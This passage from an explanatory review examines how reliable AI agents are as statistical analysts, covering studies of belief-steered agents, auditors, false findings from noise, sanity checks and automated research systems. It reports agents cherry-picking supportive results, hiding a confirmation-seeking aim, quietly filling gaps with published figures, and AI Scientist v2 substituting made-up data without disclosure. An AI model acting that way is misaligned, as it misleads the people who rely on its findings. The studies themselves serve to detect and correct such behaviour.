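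In study E, even the direction of the effect was doubtful. The treatment reached different groups at different times, and the published analysis compared newly treated groups partly with groups that had already been treated. This is like judging a new tutoring scheme against schools that started tutoring a year earlier and whose pupils are still improving. The published effect came entirely from such comparisons, and without them most specifications showed an effect in the opposite direction.

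The assessment of study A partly strengthened the original claim. All 216 specifications gave a positive effect, but the typical effect was about half the published size once the grid left out some questionable control variables. Study J's survival rate of 47% overstates the support for its claim, because 90 of the 91 surviving specifications also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

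Five of the ten papers contained a specific reassurance that their own data did not support. One stated that correcting for group assignment made no difference, but when the agents made that correction, every main result was no longer statistically significant.

The ten studies were not a random sample, so their results don't show how often published research is fragile. Low survival can also result from a small sample rather than a false claim. Gao and Xiao kept the studies anonymous to protect their authors, so outsiders can't check the individual verdicts.

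### Who decides what is valid

The survival rate depends heavily on the agent that rates the options. Of the 1,857 options in the ten lists, that agent rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624 (about a third) questionable. When Gao and Xiao matched 334 options between the two models' lists, the models gave the same rating to 66% of them.

The two models reached the same overall conclusion on six studies. On studies A, D and H, they disagreed about which significance test to use. For study H, the Claude agent chose a test based on how the original researchers had randomly assigned the treatment, and no specification survived. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a different method for handling a small number of groups, and 38% of specifications survived.

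GPT-6 Astra, acting as a third judge, agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on study H. For studies A and D, it found that no available test could support a firm conclusion. But all three models gave the same ruling on study B, where the dispute had a standard textbook answer. A survival rate is therefore more trustworthy when it depends on settled methods than on one model's choice between competing tests.

Choosing the test in advance doesn't remove all discretion either. In study A, a joint test of the 216 specifications was not significant as first designed. The code reviewer then objected that the test's comparison periods overlapped the real policy change. Moving those periods lowered the p-value to 0.035. The objection was sound, but the result now depends on a decision made after the first version of the test.

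People checked the main claim before each run and the report afterwards, but they did not change the agents' ratings. A specialist could probably review the few decisive ratings in an afternoon, since each comes with a written reason. An option missing from the list is harder to notice. For study I, GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed adjusting for the groups' different existing trends, which the Claude agents had done in every specification. Its grid gave a survival rate of 46% instead of 10%, and nothing in the grid showed that a choice was missing.

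## Agents given opposing beliefs about the answer

Gao and Xiao did not tell their 150 agents which answer to expect, but users often have an answer in mind and may mention it in the prompt. In the school example, either way of classifying P04 is equally defensible. A believer in tutoring could count P04 as tutored and report a significant benefit, while a sceptic could count it as untutored and report no clear difference.

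In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether agents' beliefs about the answer to a question steer their analysis. They gave the agents the same data but opposite beliefs.

### Four questions, two beliefs each

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs | Difference in reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect public support for welfare programmes? | International surveys of about 152,000 people | It weakens support, or it does not | 2 percentage points, in line with the beliefs |
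| Does coffee affect health? | US national health survey | Coffee is harmful, or beneficial | Pro-coffee agents reported more benefit |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | Survey of about 51,000 US high-school students | It does, or it does not | Believers reported larger effects |
| Does the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 volunteers | It does, or it does not | Believers reported larger effects |

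Miao and colleagues plot the last three differences without stating their size.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 agents for each belief on each question, or 160 in total. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, using its earlier results to decide what to try next. At the end it chose one of the 100 specifications as its finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

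The prompt called for a rigorous analysis and did not request a particular result. But it also encouraged the agent to trust its own judgment about which findings were credible, and every round began with an instruction to recall its perspective. This pushed the agent toward its assigned belief more strongly than a single mention of the belief would have.

GPT-5.4 then reviewed a summary of each chosen analysis for serious errors. It passed 137 of the 160 (86%), at similar rates for both beliefs. The differences in the table come only from these 137. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field also judged each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three passed 31. These reviewers often disagreed, so a pass doesn't mean every specialist would accept the analysis.

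For immigration, each estimate gives the change in support for welfare programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two groups' average estimates differed by 2 percentage points. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which breaks any real link with people's attitudes. Agents with opposite beliefs still reported opposite results, 0.8 percentage points apart, so their choices alone could create disagreement.

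### How the two groups moved apart

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between their results widened as they explored, and again when each agent picked one result to report.

The most influential choice in the immigration analyses was how to measure immigration. An agent could use the stock (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (recent net migration). Using a stock measure cut the odds of a positive estimate by 89%, while using a flow measure multiplied them by about five. The odds of using a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

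The logs also show two agents interpreting the same result differently. Both fitted a simple model and got small, mostly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent treated these as evidence that immigration weakens support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were distorting the result, so it added country fixed effects, which remove stable differences between countries.

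Adding country fixed effects is a standard correction, and it did not reliably favour the agent's belief. Across all the specifications, it made a positive estimate somewhat less likely. The agent was biased in deciding which result needed correcting. The physics agent may have shown the same bias when it repaired its background estimate only after getting a surprisingly low Higgs result.

Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that passed review, including some from agents with no assigned belief. The estimates were both positive and negative, with 71% negative. A statistical model could predict the sign of an estimate with a concordance of 0.92 from only a description of the choices behind the specification. Anyone who wanted a particular sign could therefore aim for it using sound methods.

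### The human study behind the experiment

The immigration question comes from an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their views on immigration policy and then analysed the same data. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the experiment to examine whether those views affected the results. According to an earlier version of their study, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, pro-immigration teams estimated more positive effects and anti-immigration teams more negative ones. Other participants gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

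Miao and colleagues put the human gap at 0.028, which makes the agents' gap 72% as large, but this comparison is unreliable. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, found that a coding error had effectively excluded 80 results that contradicted the pattern. Once they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. Miao and colleagues also describe sorting the human teams by how strongly they believed that immigration weakens support for welfare, and a researcher can believe that without opposing immigration.

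The finding about agents doesn't depend on the finding about people. People with different political views may also differ in training, but the agents differed only in their prompts.

Some of the disagreement could come from agents answering different questions, as with the split between dollars and shares in the market study. Engzell (2023) makes this criticism of the original human experiment in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, since the experiment offered several measures of immigration and six of support for welfare. But the gap between the agents persisted when Miao and colleagues prescribed both measures, so different questions can't fully explain it.

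### Steering past an auditor

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) varied the instructions more widely in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Their agents tested three hypotheses:

- Football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin.
- AI assistance makes programmers slower.
- People who watch more television news have policy views that match their stated ideology more closely.

The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate in each case. They ran 4,946 analyses in total, using four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) and five personas, which describe the attitude an agent should take.

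Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited each run by reading its full log, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected analyses that were invalid or contained invented numbers, and passed 67% of all analyses.

| Persona | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| Suspects the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Convinced the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Searches for the most supportive defensible analysis | 53% |
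| Searches in the same way, must maximise support and must hide that aim | 57% |

The most confirmation-seeking agents declared their hypothesis supported more often than the sceptical ones did, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for AI assistance. Rejecting unsound runs narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the instructions still influenced the conclusions of the analyses that were kept. Giving agents only a belief that the hypothesis was true or false had a modest effect.

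The auditor rejected confirmation-seeking runs more than twice as often as neutral ones, while the reviewer in the immigration study passed runs from both sides at about the same rate. This may be partly because the auditor saw the whole log and the reviewer saw only a summary of the final choice. But the instructions in the auditor's study were also much more extreme, so the comparison doesn't show how much seeing the whole log helped.

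### Choices missing from the list

To find out which choices led to which conclusions, a researcher has to describe the choices in a common form. Bertran and colleagues used a fixed list of categories, but a list drawn up in advance can include only the choices its author thought of. For the school, a list might cover how to classify P04 and whether to adjust for last year's marks. If two analyses matched on both, but only one dropped every pupil with no mark from last year, the list would not show the difference.

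Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, measured how much such a list can miss. Across 207 of the football runs, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a third of the 1,120 recorded choices fitted no category on the list.

ForkSCOPE builds its list from the analyses instead. A language model finds the pieces of each script that implement a decision and groups those that do the same thing but are written differently. It assigns two options to the same fork if a competent analyst couldn't use both in a single script. An analyst can adjust for both a player's age and his position, so those are separate decisions. But the same analysis can't both drop players with no skin-tone rating and fill in the missing ratings, so those are alternatives at one fork. People review the doubtful groupings.

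The system identified 317 forks in 204 agent analyses and 19 human ones. Only 17 were both common and seriously contested. Of the most frequent decisions, 60% had no counterpart in the earlier study's codebook. The new list also includes practices that such codebooks tend to omit, such as trying specifications that don't appear in the code the agent submitted.

The exact number of forks means little, because grouping the same input repeatedly gave between 281 and 317. But all 18 common forks, meaning those that at least a quarter of the analyses reached, appeared again when Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the list from scratch.

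The written reports alone revealed about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams', so checking them would not have been a good substitute for reading the code.

### When a belief has little effect

In the re-analysis of published studies, telling the agent to be supportive or critical barely changed how often it recovered the original effect size. This rate is only an indirect measure of steering, because a push towards larger effects could bring some estimates closer to the original and move others further away. The conclusions also changed little. Holtdirk and colleagues found that the agent reached the original conclusion in 82% of studies with the supportive prompt and 77% with the critical one.

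The supportive prompt was mild. It asked the agent to follow the most direct analysis and to interpret only the remaining ambiguities charitably, "while still remaining fair". More importantly, the agent had to commit to one analysis, so it could not choose from a set of 100 results.

The strength of the instruction and the freedom to search are more likely causes of the difference than the presence of a stated claim, since Bertran and colleagues also gave their agents a hypothesis and still steered them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) varied the instruction while keeping the task the same. They reused the immigration question and ran each of two agents, Claude Code on Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5, 20 times per condition.

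| Instruction | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| You believe immigration reduces support | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief also left both agents' average estimates almost unchanged, contrary to what Miao and colleagues found on the same question. The difference may be due to the newer models, or to the fact that the belief appeared once in the prompt instead of being repeated in every round. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared agents given a belief with neutral agents, not with agents given the opposite belief, and they averaged all of a run's estimates. Averaging removes the effect of picking one result, but it can't explain the whole discrepancy, because the two groups' averages in Miao and colleagues' experiment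 already differed before the agents chose a final result.

The instruction to select supportive results affected Claude Code's conclusions much more than its estimates. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%. In the neutral condition, the agent cited a rule from its analysis plan in half of its conclusions, for example that four of six outcomes had to show a significant negative effect. With the instruction, it cited a rule in only two of 20, and without one it could declare support on much the same evidence.

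Agents can still be steered when a task has one correct answer, though there is less room for it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that a similar nudge did not lower agents' overall accuracy in reproducing published numbers. But when the analysis could not be completed, the nudged agents stopped saying so and filled the gaps with the published figures.

### Evidence of selection

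A reviewer who checks one analysis can tell whether its data, model and code are sound, but not how many other analyses the agent tried first. Suppose tutoring has no effect and an agent tries 100 independent analyses, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. Analyses that share the same data aren't independent, so the real chance is lower.

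A reviewer could detect the selection from a record of every specification the agent ran, including the discarded ones. The record would need to include each specification's estimate and the reason for trying it, along with the prompt and any rule for choosing the main result. The reviewer could then compare the reported estimate with the other 99. For Claude Code's 18 supportive conclusions, the reviewer would see that only about a quarter of the estimates backed them.

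The log of a single run is not enough, because a user could run the agent 20 times for about $34 ($1.68 per run) and submit the most convenient run with a complete and honest log. The record therefore has to include abandoned runs, and the user must not be able to delete them.

For published work without such a record, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among sound analyses of the same data. It is twice the share of those analyses with results at or below the reported one, or twice the share at or above it, whichever is smaller. If 15 of 1,000 analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, m would be 0.03.

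The agents' 4,392 specifications, which cost about $100 to produce, served as the comparison set for calculating the m-values of 897 analyses by the human teams. If the human analyses had been typical of this set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of those with statistically significant results.

Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But an analyst who used a better method that agents rarely choose would also get a low m-value. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The comparison set may have other gaps, because the prompt told the agents to vary seven kinds of choice that the researchers listed in advance.

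## Whether agents can tell a real pattern from noise

Even an agent with no belief to defend can report a false finding if it runs enough tests. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level gives a "significant" result one time in 20. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, notes that this chance passes 99% with 100 tests, and that a system testing 2,000 false hypotheses overnight would get about 100 significant results.

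Statisticians have standard corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.01 from 20 tests becomes 0.2. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported findings that are false. When Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, a fixed threshold of 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 41%, and a procedure that adjusts the threshold after every test reduced it to about 1%. Any such correction needs an accurate count of the tests, including unreported ones.

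### Explanations for random numbers

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours, all random noise. He then asked Claude Code whether the data contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019) and drew a chart of the trend.

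When Kucharski pointed out that the agent had made many comparisons, it corrected for the roughly 25 tests it had run. The p-value rose to 0.475, and the agent withdrew the finding. In 25 independent tests on noise, the chance of at least one p-value as low as the original is about 38%. As with the diagnostic tests in the eye study, the agent could do the correction but did it only when someone prompted it.

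A fresh session with the same data, which were random numbers, produced three new findings, each with a section on why it mattered. One was that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, and another was that screen time went with less walking among the young and more among the old. The agent suggested plausible reasons for both, that women might count more things as leisure and that older people who use screens might be more active in general.

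The p-value for the difference between women and men was 0.0001, so a correction for 25 tests would have left it significant, at 0.0025. Even 100 independent tests on noise have only about a 1% chance of producing a p-value that small. The result may have been a rare fluke, or the agent may have used a test that didn't suit the data. Kucharski doesn't investigate which, but either way, correcting for the number of tests doesn't fully protect against mistaking noise for a pattern.

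### How often agents find something in nothing

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tested whether agents can tell a real pattern from noise. Each agent received simulated monthly investment returns and eight possible predictors. It had to build a forecasting model and judge whether the model would beat a simple benchmark, the average of all past returns. In 110 samples, none of the predictors had any relationship to the returns. In another 80, one predictor explained 1% of their variation.

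Liu then repeated the task with one more sentence in the prompt, an instruction to claim success only if the agent would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after allowing for every specification it had tried.

| Analyst | False findings | False findings with the rule | Real signals detected | Real signals detected with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
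| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Regression test corrected for the number of tests | 8% | – | 56% | – |

Without the rule, the prompt let the agents decide how much evidence was enough, so they weren't breaking any instruction. They accepted much weaker evidence than a conventional test requires, which also explains why Opus and Terra detected more of the real signals. Once Liu set the conventional test to allow as many false findings as each agent did, none of the three had a clear advantage over it.

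The extra sentence nearly eliminated false findings, but its effect on detecting real patterns varied a lot between models. Opus still did about as well as an equally strict conventional test. Sol and Terra reported so few patterns that they missed most of the real ones, including many that a strict test would have found.

The rate of false findings also depends on how a person words the request. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Four leading agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of the datasets, with Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%.

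Each dataset had nine outcomes, measured at two times. If the outcomes were independent, an analyst who tested all 18 measurements once and reported the best result would get a significant one about 60% of the time. Opus's rate is roughly the same. Reaching 88% would take about 41 independent tests, so Sol probably also searched through subgroups or different models.

Some of the agents corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this wasn't enough, because they chose which tests to count after seeing the data. For example, if an agent looks at the averages for all 18 outcomes, formally tests the three most promising and multiplies those p-values by three, its correction ignores the other 15 outcomes.

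Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require a count. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's final code on each to find the favourable ones, where the chosen analysis looks at least as good as it did originally. They then rerun the agent on both favourable and other samples and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. If p is the original p-value, a₁ the share of reruns that repeat the choice on favourable samples and a₀ the share on the others, the corrected value is p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

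For example, if an agent reports a p-value of 0.02 and repeats its choice of analysis on 60% of favourable samples and 10% of the others, the corrected value is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.098), or about 0.11. If the agent repeated its choice equally often on both, the p-value would stay at 0.02. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to near 5%. It requires many runs, as the researchers reran the agent at least 240 times for each analysis, and it corrects only for the choice of analysis, not for mistakes within it.

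Users can also ask an agent to search for a significant result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent for analysing A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some users asked it whether any seven-day period showed a significant result, and it occasionally complied. A four-week test contains 22 overlapping seven-day periods. Checking them all would once have taken an analyst hours, but an agent can do it with almost no effort.

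### Asking the same question of shuffled data

Users need a way to test an agent's "yes". *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) proposes two checks based on a general framework for trustworthy analysis, which has three principles. Predictability means a conclusion should hold up against some known reality, computability means others can carry out and repeat the analysis, and stability means the conclusion should survive reasonable changes to the data or method.

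The checks apply to yes-or-no questions. The agent gives its answer as a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and the researchers run it many times with small changes that shouldn't matter:

- Adding irrelevant columns.
- Replacing the column names with generic labels.
- Swapping the column names around while leaving the values and descriptions as they were.
- Opening the question with a strong statement that the answer is yes.
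- Opening it with a strong statement that the answer is no.

They run each variation 20 times on the real data, for 100 answers in total. They then repeat the runs on data in which they have shuffled every column separately. Any remaining link, such as one between tutoring and scores, would be due to chance, so the right answer would be no.

The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. It uses a bootstrap, which draws 100 answers at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages at or below 50, and the check passes if the p-value is below 0.05.

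The Overlap check tests whether the agent answers differently when the data contain nothing to find. It draws a smooth curve through each set of answers and measures the area that lies under both, ∫ min(f, g) dx, where f and g are the two curves. This overlap is 0 if the curves never meet and 1 if they are identical. The check passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

For a small invented example, suppose an agent considers ten times whether the tutored pupils did better. On the real data it answers 35, 45, 55, 65, 65, 70, 70, 75, 85 and 90. The average is 65.5, and fewer than one in 100 bootstrap averages would be 50 or lower, so the Yes check passes. The overlap can be worked out roughly by counting answers in ranges instead of drawing curves:

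| Answer | Real data | Shuffled data | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 21–40 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 41–60 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 61–80 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 81–100 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The smaller shares add up to 30%, an overlap of 0.3, so the Overlap check fails. The agent leans towards yes, but too many of its answers are ones it might also have given on noise. Rewolinski and colleagues read the two results together like this:

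| | Low overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Average reliably above 50** | A stable yes | A yes that may not come from the data |
| **Average not reliably above 50** | Some signal, but too little for a yes | No evidence for a yes |

### Known signals and real datasets

To test whether the checks respond to real patterns, the researchers built datasets with patterns of known strength. They fitted a regression to each real dataset, kept its predictions as the signal and added random noise. The signal accounts for 10% of the variation when the noise has nine times the signal's variance, and for 1% when it has 99 times.

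With no signal, every dataset failed both checks, as it should. As the signal grew, the answers generally rose and the overlap fell. In two datasets the answers fell instead, which was correct because the added signal was the opposite of what their questions asked about. The pattern was not perfectly regular, partly because each test used only 25 runs.

The main test used 11 real datasets and GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have replaced. Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. The table shows five of the 11 datasets.

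| Question | Average, real data | Average, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer pupils per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
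| Do culture and age affect how children copy others? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes answer was not well supported in six of the 11 datasets, though the agent's average answer was no in five of those six. Relying on a single run is risky because every dataset had at least one run that answered yes.

Only the question about pupils per teacher produced a misleading average. The mortgage question had a slightly lower average but passed both checks, and this difference depends on the threshold the researchers chose. With a threshold of 0.1 the mortgage result would have failed, and with 0.3 the pupils-per-teacher result would have passed. The answers about pupils per teacher were also unusually spread out. The agent may be unstable or the question may have several defensible analyses, and the checks can't distinguish between these explanations.

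On shuffled data, the average answer was between 7 and 32 for every dataset. The agent usually recognised noise when it had one definite question to answer, unlike with Kucharski's open-ended request. The researchers found two main causes for its mistaken yes answers. Sometimes it misread the statistics. In shuffled data about extramarital affairs, it got a p-value of 0.87 for the effect of having children and still answered 80. In other runs, it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. In shuffled data about children copying others, it found no effect of age but answered 70 because a few sites differed significantly from the rest.

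In a separate analysis with a different harness, the choice of the main variables was the most stable stage of the work and the final conclusion was the least stable. Swapping the column names tended to change conclusions most, although that could confuse a careful person too.

For eight of the datasets, five to ten runs on the real data were enough to settle the result. The difficult ones, where the answer was less clear, needed many more, and the mortgage question took about 100.

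### Stated confidence

Asking the agent how sure it is would take much less computation than rerunning the analysis many times. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent, running on the same model, read each finished analysis and estimate how many of 100 similar reruns would give a more positive answer. They compared each estimate with the share of the other runs that did.

Agents' estimates of where their answer ranked among many had a correlation with the true rank of 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70 regardless of the true rank. This is an unusual measure of confidence because agents estimated how their answer ranked, not whether it was right, so it may understate how well they can judge their answers.

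Liu's agents answered a more natural question, how likely their model was to beat the benchmark over the next 360 months. They were overconfident, as were the agents that gave forecast intervals for the simulated delivery company.

| Agent | Average stated probability when it predicted success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% |

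Once Liu knew whether the agent had said yes or no, the stated probability hardly helped to predict which models would succeed. An agent that said 75% was not noticeably more reliable than one that said 55%. Subtracting about 20 points could correct for a consistent overestimate, but it would not make the probabilities better at separating successes from failures.

The same weakness appears outside data analysis. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests how leading models answer questions from documents and reports that 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80 out of 100.

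### Stable answers that are still wrong

An agent can pass both sanity checks and still be wrong. It could conclude that tutoring raised scores every time it analyses the real data, and never when it analyses shuffled data, even though families chose whether to sign up and those who did may have differed in other ways. An agent could also pass both checks while always measuring trading volume in dollars when the user meant shares.

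The checks also miss flukes in the data. An agent asked repeatedly whether the women in Kucharski's simulation had more leisure activities would probably say yes each time, and no when given shuffled copies of the data. The difference does exist in those 100 rows, but it isn't evidence about anyone else. Finding out whether a pattern is a fluke takes new data, because rerunning an agent on the same data tests only the agent.

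Shuffling can hide a fault, such as treating pupils as independent when the school tutored whole classes. If one of the tutored classes has an excellent teacher, the agent may report a significant effect of tutoring. Shuffling scatters the good scores across all the classes, so the same faulty method finds no effect in the shuffled data, and the agent passes both checks. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest developing ways to remove the signal while keeping more of the data's structure.

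An effect can also pass the test against shuffled data and still be too small to matter. The researchers therefore repeated the test against data with a 1% signal instead of pure noise. Two of the five datasets that had passed the first test, on mortgages and on red cards in football, failed this one.

### Training an agent to choose valid tests

Researchers can also train an agent to use better statistics, instead of checking it from outside. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the errors this training is meant to prevent. GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations also had a higher share of cancer cells in the sample. It noticed a few extreme values but fitted a straight line anyway, and those points produced a highly significant result. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant association.

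Fisher-R1 comes in two sizes, both built on small open Qwen2.5-Coder models. The researchers generated 8,642 practice tasks covering 27 statistical methods, each with simulated data and a reference result from a suitable test. They first trained the model on 3,851 worked solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model made eight attempts at a task and training favoured those that earned more reward than the average for the eight.

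The reward depends mostly on how close the agent's p-value is to the reference. Comparing p-values directly would be misleading, since 0.5 and 0.6 are practically the same evidence, while 0.1 and 0.0000000001 are worlds apart, and both pairs differ by about 0.1. The researchers therefore convert each p-value to a z-score, the number of standard errors from zero that would produce it. For example, p = 0.05 becomes 1.96. Scores above 5 count as 5. The reward is:

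0.9 × exp(−|z − z*|) + 0.1 × (1 if the conclusion is right, otherwise 0)

Here z comes from the agent's p-value and z* from the reference. An attempt without working notes, code and a readable answer earns nothing.

In one practice task, the agent must determine whether two groups of web servers differ in response time. A few responses are very slow, so the reference answer uses a rank-based test, which gives p = 0.018. An agent that compares averages gets p = 0.071 and wrongly reports no significant difference. The score is based on the corresponding z-scores, 2.36 and 1.80, and the agent earns about 0.52 out of 1.

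The reward does not depend on which test the agent chooses, because several tests may be defensible. An analysis counts as valid if its result is close to the reference, so a sound but unusual method can score lower, as in the eye study. But the agent has no reason to hunt for small p-values, because some practice tasks contain no effect and a spuriously low p-value on those reduces the reward.

The researchers tested the result on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on published economics and biology papers and on medical teaching materials. The 222 hard tasks involve either data with deliberately added faults or methods that need careful set-up, such as Cox models. In the table, a p-value counts as close if its z-score is within 0.5 of the reference and the conclusion is right.

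| Model | Easy: right conclusion | Easy: close p-value | Hard: right conclusion | Hard: close p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |

After training, a small model matched GPT-5.4 and did slightly better on the hard tasks, though OpenAI has since released much stronger models. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company could run a model of this size on its own computers. But two thirds of the trained model's p-values on hard tasks were wrong by the stricter standard, and random guessing would get about half of the conclusions right.

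Much of the improvement came from fewer operational failures rather than better choices of test. Miao and colleagues compared one run of the smaller, 7B model on each task before and after training. Strict successes rose from 124 to 212. Runs that failed for operational reasons fell from 185 to 36, while errors in choosing the method fell only from 50 to 29. The model did improve on particular methods, though. On tasks that call for a rank correlation, as in the tumour example, its successes rose from 7 to 42 out of 55.

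Data with added faults, such as missing or impossible values, remained difficult, and the trained 7B model succeeded on only 23% of those tasks. The training also covers only one hypothesis at a time and does not teach correction for multiple tests. Fisher-R1 may choose a better test for education and leisure than Claude Code did, but it has not learned to correct for the other 24 tests.

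## What a reader of the final report can detect

A reader can correct a p-value for 25 tests only if the report mentions all 25. Detecting many other faults depends on facts that an agent may leave out of its write-up, such as which data it used or how many results it discarded.

Most of the evidence on what a report reveals comes from agents that do machine-learning research. These agents devise a method, train a model and write a paper about how well it works. Some of their faults have no close counterpart in ordinary statistics. For example, they can choose an easy dataset to make their method look good, while an agent analysing the school's test scores has only one set of scores to use. But both kinds of agent choose among results, describe code in prose and copy numbers from files into sentences. Evidence about those steps should apply reasonably well to statistical analysis, although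 the error rates may differ.

### Four faults in automated research

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that turn a research task into a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle so that it could not have appeared in the models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape", determines whether the row is accepted. The systems had to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

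Luo and colleagues first tested whether agents prefer easy datasets. They gave each agent a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, with meaningless names and the best previous score on each, and asked it to choose four. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels in 47% of cases, compared with 18% when the list did not include previous scores. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, however hard they were.

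To detect data leakage, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had obtained them by replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, rather than by using the test answers, and it did not always disclose the replacement in the paper.

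In another test, the systems had two equally valid measures of accuracy, with labels altered so that one measure looked worse. Neither system consistently reported the one that looked better. When the prompt listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it looked better. The AI Scientist v2 often used a measure of its own instead of either.

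The clearest fault was choosing which experiment to report after seeing the test scores. Researchers are supposed to choose between candidate methods using other data and use the test set only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five completed experiments from each project and reversed their test scores, so that the best candidate in training now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choice as before. But The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the candidate that was worst in training to choosing it 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Reporting the winner's test score exaggerates how good the method is, just as reporting the lowest of 20 p-values exaggerates the evidence.

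### The same audit with and without the logs

For each fault, Luo and colleagues then had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 projects, half of which contained the fault. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
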